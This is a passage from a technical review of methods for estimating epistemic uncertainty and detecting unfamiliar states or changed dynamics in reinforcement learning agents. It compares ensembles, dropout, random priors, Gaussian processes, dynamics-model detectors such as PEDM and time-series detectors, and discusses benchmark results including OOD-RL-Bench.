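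The evidence from reinforcement learning is thin. It comes mostly from grid worlds, simple control tasks and games, and nobody in the work described here has run the equivalent of the label-noise test on a deployed agent. Such a test is feasible wherever there is a simulator. The designer removes most of the records for one type of state, retrains the networks and checks that the epistemic estimate rises there. Then the designer restores the records, makes the outcomes in another type of state more random, retrains again and checks that the estimate barely changes. The number of visits has to stay fixed in the second step, because the extra randomness can otherwise leave some states with too little data, as the wind did on the cliff.

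The clinical display that Festor and colleagues proposed depends more on an accurate split, because it shows both numbers and attaches different advice to each. If a lack of data inflates the aleatoric estimate, as it did for the rare patient in the first table, clinicians will see the outcome presented as a matter of chance when the agent has too few records.

Kirchhof and colleagues advise choosing whichever estimate works best for the task, whatever it is called. They accept that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" remain useful for describing what an estimate is meant to capture. For an alarm, this means scoring candidates directly on how well they rank unfamiliar states above familiar ones. A benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues gives a reason to include methods other than ensembles. Their best detector of corrupted images measured how far an image's internal representation lay from those of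 the training images. This distance was uncorrelated with the images' ambiguity, and its correlation with an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty was only 0.15. But they had tuned the detector on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

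## Estimating what the agent has not learned

A runtime alarm must estimate epistemic uncertainty in the time between two actions. Most alternatives to a standard ensemble either approximate one with less computation or try to keep its members' predictions from converging where they have no data.

### Ensembles and false agreement

The networks in an ensemble start training from different random weights. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network also learns from a different random sample of the data. At runtime, every network predicts the Q-value of the proposed action, and the variance of these predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

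Suppose a robot arm has practised at the left and right ends of a workbench and nowhere else. Five networks predict the Q-value of reaching forward:

| Position of the arm | Predicted Q-values | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of the bench (familiar) | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Behind the bench (unfamiliar) | 4, 9, 12, 7, 13 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Middle of the bench (unfamiliar) | 10.3, 10.3, 10.4, 10.2, 10.3 | 10.3 | 0.004 |

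The alarm works behind the bench, where the variance is 540 times as high as at the left end. It fails in the middle, where the arm has never been, because the networks' outputs differ even less there than at the left end. If a pillar stands in the middle, the arm will hit it without warning.

This false agreement arises because the data fix the predictions at both ends of the gap, so different starting weights hardly matter. Suppose the Q-value is about 10.0 at the left end and 10.6 at the right. If every network joins these values by a nearly straight line, they all predict about 10.3 halfway between. Behind the bench there are data on one side only, so small differences in slope make the networks' predictions spread apart with distance.

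Nothing in the training of an ensemble encourages its networks to differ. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues point out in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) that the networks differ only through their starting weights, the randomness of training, and any differences in data or architecture. Many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions, so large networks often end up computing very similar functions, and using a more powerful network does not solve this problem.

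The networks will also agree if they all receive the same misleading input. For example, if five networks read only a sepsis patient's cluster number, their disagreement cannot show that the patient is unlike the rest of the cluster. A shared vision network can have the same effect if it represents a strange image in nearly the same way as an ordinary one.

Ten separate networks need about ten times the computation and memory of one. A common way to reduce this is to share the hidden layers and give each member only its own output layer, or "head". This takes little more computation and memory than a single network, but it makes the members more alike.

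### Dropout and the first comparisons

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons of a single network at runtime as well as during training. For each decision, the system runs the same state through the network many times and takes the variance of the outputs. This requires training and storing only one network, but each decision needs many passes through it.

The variance across dropout passes depends on the dropout rate, and it need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, suppose a network has one neuron that stays on in 95% of passes, and the correct answer is always 10. Training sets the neuron's output to 10, so the network returns 10 in 95% of passes and 0 in the rest. The variance is 4.75 whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. Real networks spread the answer over many neurons, which makes the variance much smaller but does not guarantee that it falls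 with more data. Concrete dropout, a variant that learns a separate rate for each layer, should in principle adapt to the data.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) ran an early comparison of bootstrapped heads, ordinary dropout and concrete dropout for estimating uncertainty. Their agent crossed a small grid from a random start in the left half to a random goal in the right half. For the test they swapped the two halves, which produced states the agent had never met. With ten bootstrapped heads, uncertainty fell in the training grid as the agent learned and stayed higher in the swapped grid throughout. Neither form of dropout was reliable. Their uncertainty estimates sometimes rose during training, and at some stages they were higher in the familiar grid than in the swapped one.

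A year later, Sedlmeier and colleagues built these estimators into a detector called UBOOD and tested it on progressively larger changes to the environment. In the grid, they shifted the start and goal step by step towards each other's side. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small rocket, they moved the landing pad from the upper left towards the lower right. They scored the detector by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of anomalies caught. The ensembles scored 0.674 to 0.958 in the grid and up to 0.903 in LunarLander, and tended to score higher on larger changes. Concrete dropout scored 0.020 to 0.738 in the grid and 0.280 to 0.484 in LunarLander, with no such pattern, even with 40 or 80 passes per decision. The ensembles' uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell.

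The lowest ensemble score is less informative than it looks. In the mildest change to the grid, 64% of the combinations of start and goal columns also occur in training, so many of the states labelled anomalous are familiar. And if a test contains equal numbers of normal and anomalous states, a detector that flags everything already has an F1 of 0.667. The large changes give clearer evidence, and the ensembles were well ahead on those. But both environments were deterministic, so neither study shows whether random outcomes would also have been flagged.

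### Fixed random prior functions

Sedlmeier and colleagues also tested a cheap addition to the ensemble. Each member *k* gets a second network with random weights that never change, called a prior function, and its output joins the prediction:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Here *f* is the part that learns, *p* is the fixed prior and β sets the prior's weight. Training makes *f* cancel the prior only where there are data, so the members should disagree elsewhere. Each member needs one extra pass through a fixed network. In the 2019 grid, the prior widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar states, and in 2020 it gave the best results on LunarLander.

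Whether a prior repairs the false agreement at the workbench depends on its shape. Take two members with β at 1, and suppose again that the learned parts form straight lines between the two ends:

| | Left end | Right end | Middle, if the prior bends | Middle, if the prior is straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A: prior + learned part | 3 + 7 = 10 | 1 + 9.6 = 10.6 | −1 + 8.3 = 7.3 | 2 + 8.3 = 10.3 |
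| Member B: prior + learned part | −2 + 12 = 10 | 0 + 10.6 = 10.6 | 4 + 11.3 = 15.3 | −1 + 11.3 = 10.3 |

The prior reveals the missing data only if it bends between the two ends. If it is straight, it cancels out in the middle as well as at the ends, and both members give 10.3 again.

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to three separate clusters of points. They compared an ensemble without priors to one with the usual priors, which are ordinary random networks. Both ensembles became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random networks were almost linear over the whole range. When the researchers replaced them with sums of randomly chosen cosine waves, uncertainty grew with distance from the data. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly these waves vary.

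They repeated the test on eight standard regression datasets. For each, they sorted the records by one input, withheld the middle third and trained on the rest, which reproduces the workbench problem on real data. The AUROC below measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar points from withheld points that the model predicted badly:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Ordinary random prior | Cosine prior |
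|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.924 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.603 |
| Naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.779 |
| Power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.907 |
| Wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| Mean | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.844 |

The improvement is uneven, and on the robot-arm data all three methods are close to chance. The last column also uses the length scale that gave the best average detection among those tried. Someone building an alarm cannot choose it this way, because they have no examples of the states that will turn out to be unfamiliar. The plain ensemble's uncertainty had the highest average correlation with the size of the prediction error, at 0.30 against 0.18 for the cosine prior. An estimator can therefore be good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but poor at ranking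 how wrong the predictions are.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network is a single network that outputs an amount of evidence alongside its prediction. On the sepsis ward, it could output a count of survivors and a count of deaths for each dose. These counts define a beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about the chance of survival. If each count starts at 1, the common patient type, with 2,000 records and 60% survival, gets counts of 1,201 and 801, and the variance of the estimated survival chance is about 0.0001. The rare type, with four patients, all of whom survived, gets counts of 5 and 1 and a variance of about 0.02. For returns that can take any value, the network instead outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances.

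This takes one pass at runtime, which is about as little computation as an estimator can need. However, a neural network learns a function that outputs the counts rather than counting records, and no training example shows what that function should return where there are no data. An ordinary evidential network can therefore extrapolate a high count to an unfamiliar patient, just as it can extrapolate a high Q-value.

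PostNet, the evidential network that Charpentier and colleagues tested, avoids this by tying the count to an estimate of how densely the training data lie around the input. This probably explains why it did so well in their experiments. But it also makes PostNet depend on the density estimate, and Blattmann and colleagues note that deep density models sometimes assign a high likelihood to kinds of data that were absent from their training set.

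### Distance from the data

A Gaussian process builds the effect of distance directly into the estimate. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that states how strongly the values at two inputs should be related given the distance between them. With a common kernel, a single noise-free training point and a starting variance of 1, the epistemic variance at distance *d* from that point is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

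where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ at 1, the variance is 0 at the training point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The predicted values do not appear in the formula, and the same is true with many training points. The middle of the workbench would therefore get a high variance however neatly a straight line fits the two ends, provided that it lies several length scales from either.

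The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. Practical versions use approximations, which can underestimate the variance far from the data if they have too few components. They also make the Gaussian process the last layer of a neural network, because raw distances between images or long patient records mean little. However, the lower layers may map an unfamiliar patient close to a familiar one. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can distort distances. At runtime, it needs one pass through the network and a small calculation for the variance.

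Blattmann and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble and with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each of its weights. The task was to predict which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years of diagnosis; 7% did. They use "prior" to mean any assumption about the function that is built into the model before training. An ensemble's prior is implicit because it follows from the architecture and the starting weights, whereas with SNGP the designer specifies that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data.

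All three methods predicted deaths equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86, and their probabilities were well calibrated for patients like those in the training data. But the ensemble and the Bayesian network gave systematically biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty, while SNGP's were more reliable. A hospital could not have chosen between the methods by checking their accuracy on familiar patients. The study is limited evidence about agents because its models predict but do not act. The comparison is also hard to verify because nobody knows the correct epistemic uncertainty for a real patient. Blattmann and colleagues used a toy dataset to interpret the differences between the methods.

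### Learning from the agent's own estimates

The estimators so far assume that the data supply the correct target values. In Q-learning, the targets come mostly from the agent's own value estimates for the next state. Researchers also call this bootstrapping, although it is unrelated to the random subsets of data used in a bootstrapped ensemble.

If all the networks in an ensemble share the same target, their disagreement concerns only the next step. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) call such an estimate myopic, in contrast to value uncertainty, which also includes gaps in the data that the policy will reach later. An ensemble can capture value uncertainty if each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, because disagreement about later states then spreads back to earlier ones.

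Random priors interfere with this process. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show the problem by writing out the target for a network with a learned part *f* and a prior *g*. Moving the prior to the side of the reward leaves *f* with the usual update, but with the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

Suppose a step earns no reward, γ is 0.9, and the prior is 3 in the current state and −1 in the next. The learned part then trains on a reward of −3.9. A perfect learner would cancel these terms over an episode, but a real network fits them imperfectly, and bootstrapping carries the errors back through the value estimates.

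Their remedy, temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the work among three networks. A base network learns the Q-value from the real rewards alone. A corrector learns to cancel the prior in the states that the agent visits. The remainder, *g* plus the corrector *c*, should be near zero in familiar states and large elsewhere. A further network learns how much of this remainder lies ahead, and once training has converged, the total epistemic part for each prior is

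$$u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,(g+c)(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The variance of *u* across priors is the uncertainty about the Q-value. This form would suit an alarm because the remainder at the current step indicates that the state is unfamiliar, while the sum indicates that the policy is heading towards unfamiliar states.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested TUD on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They froze a partly trained policy, let only the value networks learn, and labelled test states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often the policy visited similar ones. On the pole task, TUD had a higher AUROC than ordinary temporal-difference learning across the length scales they tried. The ordinary method gave nearly the same uncertainty for all the pole states they plotted. On the cheetah task, TUD was better only for length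 scales of 2.5 and above. Each result comes from three training runs, and both methods predicted poorly in parts of the unfamiliar region. TUD is meant for exploration, where a false alarm only sends the agent to an uninformative state, so its value as an alarm in a deployed agent is untested.

### One network in place of an ensemble

Zanger and colleagues propose a cheaper route to value uncertainty, which they call universal value-function uncertainties (UVU). It uses one fixed random network *g* and one network *u* that learns. An older method, random network distillation, trains *u* to copy *g* on the training states and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. That error is myopic. UVU instead invents a reward for which *g* is exactly the right value function:

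$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

The network *u* then learns from this reward by ordinary temporal-difference updates, with the next action drawn from the policy under evaluation. At runtime, the epistemic estimate is the squared difference between *u* and *g*. Where the updates have converged, *u*(*s*,*a*) equals *r_g* + γ*u*(*s′*,*a′*), and subtracting *g*(*s*,*a*) from both sides gives

$$u(s,a) - g(s,a) = \gamma\,\big[u(s',a') - g(s',a')\big]$$

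The error at one step is the error at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ. If the data cover everything the policy will do until the end of the episode, the error is zero throughout. If the policy takes an action that the data do not contain, the error there remains uncorrected and spreads to earlier steps. Suppose it is 0.6 at that action and γ is 0.7. The error is then 0.42 one step earlier and 0.29 two steps earlier, even though the data cover both of those steps. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, whereas random network distillation would give a value near zero until the untried action itself.

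This early warning makes an alarm harder to interpret. The sepsis model sets γ to 1, so the error would not fade at all, and a high score could come from a gap in the data four hours ahead or three days ahead.

A single random target may also happen to lie close to *u* in an unfamiliar state. Zanger and colleagues therefore averaged 128 outputs of one UVU model in a simple chain of states, and the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of an ensemble of 128 networks. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, UVU's expected error equals the variance of an ensemble. They also tested UVU on a set of grid tasks where the agent has to reject the tasks it cannot perform, which is much like deciding when to raise a runtime alarm. UVU performed as well as large ensembles with far less computation.

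The proof also implies that if UVU matches an ensemble, it should share the ensemble's blind spots, including false agreement in places like the middle of the workbench.

### The scale of the return

An ensemble's variance is in squared units of return. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and the networks learn Q-values ten times as large, the variance at the left end of the bench rises from 0.02 to 2, and the variance behind it rises from 10.8 to 1,080. An alarm threshold set for the old agent would not work for the new one.

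Dividing by the typical size of the values solves this part of the problem. Diaz-Bone and colleagues keep a running estimate of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the agent's values and divide the values by it, so one exploration setting works across tasks. An alarm could divide the standard deviation by the same gap. If the gap is 20, the standard deviation of 0.14 at the left end becomes 0.007, and the 3.3 behind the bench becomes 0.16.

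A single divisor does not help when the scale of the return changes within an episode. A car that earns a reward for every kilometre has a large return ahead of it at the start of a journey and almost none near the end. The networks' predictions may differ by less near the end because little return remains, even if the road is unfamiliar. The remainder *g* + *c* in TUD learning and the error in UVU avoid much of this problem, because their scale comes from the random network and not from the reward.

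### Several equally good actions

In some systems, a monitor has access only to the action each network recommends, not to its Q-values. Disagreement about actions is a less reliable sign of missing knowledge than disagreement about Q-values. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, half the networks may steer left and half right, even though all of them have learned the situation well.

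Eilers, Burton and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, studied how equally good moves affect an ensemble's uncertainty estimate on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. Moves such as "up" and "right" can't be meaningfully averaged, so they counted how many agents chose each move and took the variance of the counts. With ten agents and four possible moves, if all ten choose "right", the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 18.75. If five choose "up" and five "right", the variance is 6.25. A low variance therefore indicates uncertainty, whereas for Q-values a high variance does. Along the diagonals leading to the goal, two moves were equally good, so the method classed even familiar states as uncertain.

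The correction subtracts the disagreement that would exist even if the obstacle were known. This is the variance of the counts when a known obstacle replaces the unknown one in the same place. The test covered every possible position of the unknown obstacle and the agent. Without a monitor, the average probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.2%. Monitoring with the uncorrected measure reduced it to 0.39%, and with the corrected measure to 0.25%. The false-alarm rates were nearly the same, at about 11%.

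The correction needs a familiar counterpart for every unfamiliar situation. In the grid this is easy because the experimenters know which object is new, but a system that could identify the new object at runtime would have little need for the alarm. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable counterpart to future work. Where Q-values are available, a simpler solution is to compare the networks' values for the same action. If two doses each offer an 80% chance of survival, the networks may select different doses, but well-trained networks will still estimate 80% for each dose.

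### Disagreement in imagined futures

Some agents also learn a model of their environment and practise on sequences it generates. When the input is a camera image, the model usually compresses it into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. An ensemble of such predictors can measure uncertainty about each step, and one might expect its members to disagree strongly whenever a generated sequence has gone wrong.

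In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on the type of latent model found in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. They trained the model on four simulated control tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five one-step predictors. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and carried out the same actions in the simulator. The difference between the predicted and actual body positions grew in both cases. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting state was familiar; when it was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error remained.

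Berger and colleagues argue that the model pulls imagined sequences back towards situations that were common in training. A robot that starts in a strange posture soon moves normally in the imagined version, whatever the real robot does. The predictors agree because the imagined states are familiar, which is another form of false agreement. The model also overestimated rewards, probably because the common situations in training were mostly successful ones. In one example, by contrast, models that work directly with joint positions and speeds made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start, and the uncertainty stayed high. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the pull as qualitative, since it comes from two-dimensional pictures of the model's movements.

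The result is most serious for agents that plan many steps ahead without new observations. When the model received a real observation at every step, its error from unfamiliar starts was high at first but fell over time, so an alarm that scores each new image avoids this failure. The experiment does not show how often such an alarm would miss an unfamiliar image, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high ensemble disagreement. That choice would have excluded any state on which the ensemble falsely agreed from the start.

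## Detecting unfamiliar states and changed dynamics directly

The estimators in the previous section detect unfamiliar states through the agent's value predictions. Another approach compares incoming states, or the changes between them, with records of normal operation. This works with any agent, including one that has no Q-values, but it measures only how unusual a situation is, which may have little to do with whether the agent's action there is wrong.

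### Distance and density

The simplest detectors score one state at a time. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state *x* lies from the average training state μ, allowing for how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training states, and λ*I* is a small correction that keeps the inverse stable when Σ is hard to estimate. Suppose blood pressure and heart rate are both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.8 because the heart usually speeds up when pressure falls. A patient with low pressure (−2) and a fast heart rate (+2) gets a score of 4.4. A patient with equally low pressure and a slow heart rate (−2) gets a score of 40. Each measurement is two standard deviations from its mean in both patients, but low pressure hardly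 ever occurs with a slow heart rate.

Mahalanobis distance assumes the training states form a single cloud. The robot arm from the previous section practised only at the left and right ends of a workbench, so its average position is the middle, where it has never been. Mahalanobis distance would give the middle the lowest score. Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake. It places a small bump of probability on every training state, adds up the bumps and scores a new state by the negative logarithm of the total. There are no bumps near the middle of the bench, so the score there is high. But density is hard to estimate when each state has many measurements, because the training states are then sparse everywhere.

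An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a state into a few numbers and reconstructs the state from them. It trains only on normal states, so a high reconstruction error suggests that a state is unfamiliar. But a powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar states well and so fail to flag them.

All these scores are available before the agent acts, but those that use the state alone cannot detect an unfamiliar action. They also give rare states high scores even if the agent handles them well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in two simulated tasks where the robot moves briefly to a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement makes up little of the data, so density-based detectors gave it higher scores than the anomalies, and some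 detectors had an AUROC below 0.3.

### Warning before the action and after it

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. With an ensemble of *M* such models, the disagreement score is the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean prediction:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

This applies the idea of disagreement about Q-values to predicted states. The formula needs only the current state and the proposed action, so it can trigger an alarm before the agent acts. For the same reason, it cannot detect when a familiar action has a different effect than before.

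Haider and colleagues designed the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) to detect such changes. It has five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for every measurement in the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, waits for the real one and takes the squared distance to the closest of the 1,000 draws:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

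Here *m* indexes the networks and *k* the draws from each. Taking the minimum means that one good prediction is enough to classify a transition as normal. It also gives some protection against false alarms from chance, because when several outcomes are likely, each should lie close to some of the draws.

Suppose an infusion pump sticks at a low vasopressor dose. The patient's mean blood pressure is 58 mmHg and the agent orders a high dose, as it has done for many similar patients. The table considers blood pressure only and assumes that each network predicts a standard deviation of 2 mmHg:

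| | Working pump | Stuck pump |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures predicted by the five networks | 68, 69, 69, 69, 70 | 68, 69, 69, 69, 70 |
| Ensemble disagreement, before the dose | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pressure four hours later | 70 | 59 |
| PEDM score, four hours after the dose | close to 0 | about 12 |

The disagreement score is identical in both columns. PEDM detects the fault, but only after the patient has gone four hours with too little of the drug. PEDM also gives no warning if the agent orders the dose at which the pump is stuck. If the pump reports the dose it delivers, comparing that dose with the order is simpler and faster than using any of these detectors.

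PEDM can also miss the fault if patients respond unpredictably. If the predicted standard deviation were 4 mmHg instead of 2, several of the 1,000 draws would fall within half a unit of 59, and the score would be close to 0. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that enough draws would, in theory, bring the score close to 0 for any anomaly, although they did not see this with 200 draws per network. A draw is less likely to match a real state by chance because it would have to match many measurements at once, but aleatoric uncertainty still limits how small a change the detector can find.

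Haider and colleagues tested the difference between disagreement and prediction error on a single ensemble, so differences in training cannot explain the result. They used four simulated control tasks with severe disturbances, such as heavier body parts, an outside force or altered actions. The first row scores the ensemble by the variance of all its draws, which includes the spread within each network as well as the disagreement between networks:

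| AUROC | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance to the observed next state (PEDM) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The variance was no better than chance in two of the tasks. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions in anomalous states, which is the false agreement described in the previous section. But in the first steps after a change in the dynamics, a simpler explanation is that the networks agree because the state and action are familiar.

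In Haider and colleagues' comparison, no detector did much better than chance on disturbances of about 1%, and the best average AUROC in any task was 0.60. They consider these misses acceptable because the agent's rewards barely changed. This seems reasonable for a momentary disturbance but less so for a slowly failing part, where the small change is the start of a large one.

### Using a window of recent steps

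Evidence that is too weak at any single step can become clear over several. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from a normal level:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

In this formula, *e* is the monitored quantity, ν is its normal average and *k* is a slack that stops small random deviations from accumulating. Suppose a worn pump leaves blood pressure 3 mmHg below its predicted value at each step. If *e* is this shortfall, ν is 0 and *k* is 1, the sum grows by 2 per step and passes a threshold of 7 at the fourth step. A single shortfall of 3 would add only 2, and the sum would return to zero within two normal steps.

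Nasvytis and colleagues argue that researchers have tested detectors too often on noise that is independent from step to step. Dust on a camera lens causes a run of similar errors instead. They model this by making each error depend on an earlier one, for example

$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is fresh noise and φ sets how much of the previous error remains. With φ at 0.95, consecutive errors are much alike, so the change from one state to the next may look nearly normal, and a one-step prediction error may miss the fault.

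Their detector, DEXTER, therefore treats each measurement as a time series. It computes many features of a recent window, such as the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies. An isolation forest then scores the features. This algorithm splits the training data at random values until each point is alone, and it counts a point as unusual if it takes few splits to isolate. DEXTER uses one forest per measurement and averages their scores. A variant called DEXTER+C accumulates the scores over time like a cumulative sum.

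Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 features per measurement with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value *x*_w is to the earlier values in the window:

$$k = c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Big)$$

The constant *c* sets the scale of the similarity, and σ sets its sensitivity. Suppose one patient's last five pressure readings are all 70, and another's are 60, 80, 60, 80 and 70. Both windows have a mean of 70, but with *c* at 1 and σ at 20, the similarity is 1 for the steady patient and 0.37 for the unstable one. The mean should therefore reveal a shift in level, and the similarity a change in how the readings fluctuate.

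Aljaafari and colleagues use ten-step windows for both detectors. That length suits a robot that takes many readings per second, but on the sepsis ward ten steps last 40 hours, more than half of a three-day episode.

### OOD-RL-Bench and the matched-time control

Early benchmarks mostly changed the physics of a simulator or corrupted its observations. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) did both in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles were the best of the three uncertainty methods they tested. Haider and colleagues added more complex robots and changes to the agent's actions, and Nasvytis and colleagues added noise correlated over time.

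A typical test of this kind compares steps before and after an anomaly begins, so it favours any score that rises with time, as the first section explained. It also penalises a score that falls, as happened with the robots' opening movements.

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, to control for this. They trained one deep Q-network on LunarLander, where eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state, including its position, speed and tilt. Eight detectors learned from 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. The researchers introduced each of nine anomalies at step 166 of 20 further episodes.

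Each anomalous episode has a matched normal episode with the same random seed. The matched-time AUROC compares each score in the anomalous episode, such as the one at step 300, with scores from the same stretch of the normal episode.

To show the size of the problem, Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of entirely normal episodes as anomalous. The trajectory-divergence detector from the first section had an AUROC of 0.812 on these imaginary anomalies, and five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. With real anomalies, the control reduced PEDM's average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.874 and the divergence detector's from 0.901 to 0.539.

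| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
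| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The time-series detector here computes simple statistics over a moving window and is not DEXTER. The ensemble predicts next states, so we cannot infer from its result how well disagreement about Q-values would have performed.

The averages hide large differences between anomalies. The next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each one, along with its false-positive rate at 95% detection:

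| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every measurement | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Measurements drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Values of some measurements shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Sudden shift in the level and spread of all measurements | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 |
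| Engine repeats an old command (stuck actuator) | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Every movement larger than normal (dynamics scaling) | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| The same change, introduced gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Observations arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Movement altered only when the main engine fires (action-conditioned dynamics) | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

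Detecting corrupted observations is nearly solved here, except for delayed observations, which look normal individually. Changed dynamics are harder to detect. The main result for dynamics scaling comes from movements 2.2 times as large as normal, and PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.608 when they were only 1.15 times as large.

The stuck actuator is the fault most like the stuck pump, and a density detector ranked first on this fault even though it ignores actions. Mittag and colleagues explain that the wrong engine commands soon carry the spacecraft into unusual states. On the ward, the equivalent would be a patient with unusual measurements after hours on the wrong dose. The normal episode used for comparison is matched in time but not in state, because the two spacecraft behave differently once the fault has begun. Detectors therefore earn credit for detecting the consequences of a fault as well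 as the fault itself.

The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may result partly from the labels. The fault acts only when the agent fires the main engine, but the labels mark every step after the onset as anomalous. If the main engine fires in 30% of those steps, a detector that is perfect on them and at chance on the rest has an AUROC of only 0.65. PEDM scores each step separately, so 0.636 may be close to the best it could do.

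The cumulative sum performed no better than chance on average, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit gradual changes. This is probably because it accumulates deviations from the average state. During a normal descent, a spacecraft deviates from its average state for long periods, so the sum grows even without a fault. Accumulating prediction errors instead, as in the pump example, would largely avoid this.

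### Why PEDM's alarms came so late

PEDM's average delay of 271.9 steps was caused by its threshold, since the method has to wait only one step for the observed outcome. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold to the highest score on held-out normal data, while most other detectors used a high percentile. The anomalous scores were usually higher than the normal scores from the same part of the episode, which is enough for a good AUROC, but they seldom exceeded the highest normal score. Episodes without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, the maximum possible.

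For dynamics scaling, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297.3 steps, while the detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 26.9 steps. With these thresholds, the time-series detector would have been far more useful despite its slightly lower AUROC.

Haider and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in their own threshold rule. On HalfCheetah, which has long episodes and therefore more validation data, PEDM achieved an F1 of 0.60 with the threshold set at the highest normal score and 0.83 with it set at the mean normal score. A larger sample of normal steps tends to contain a higher maximum, so collecting more data makes the rule less sensitive.

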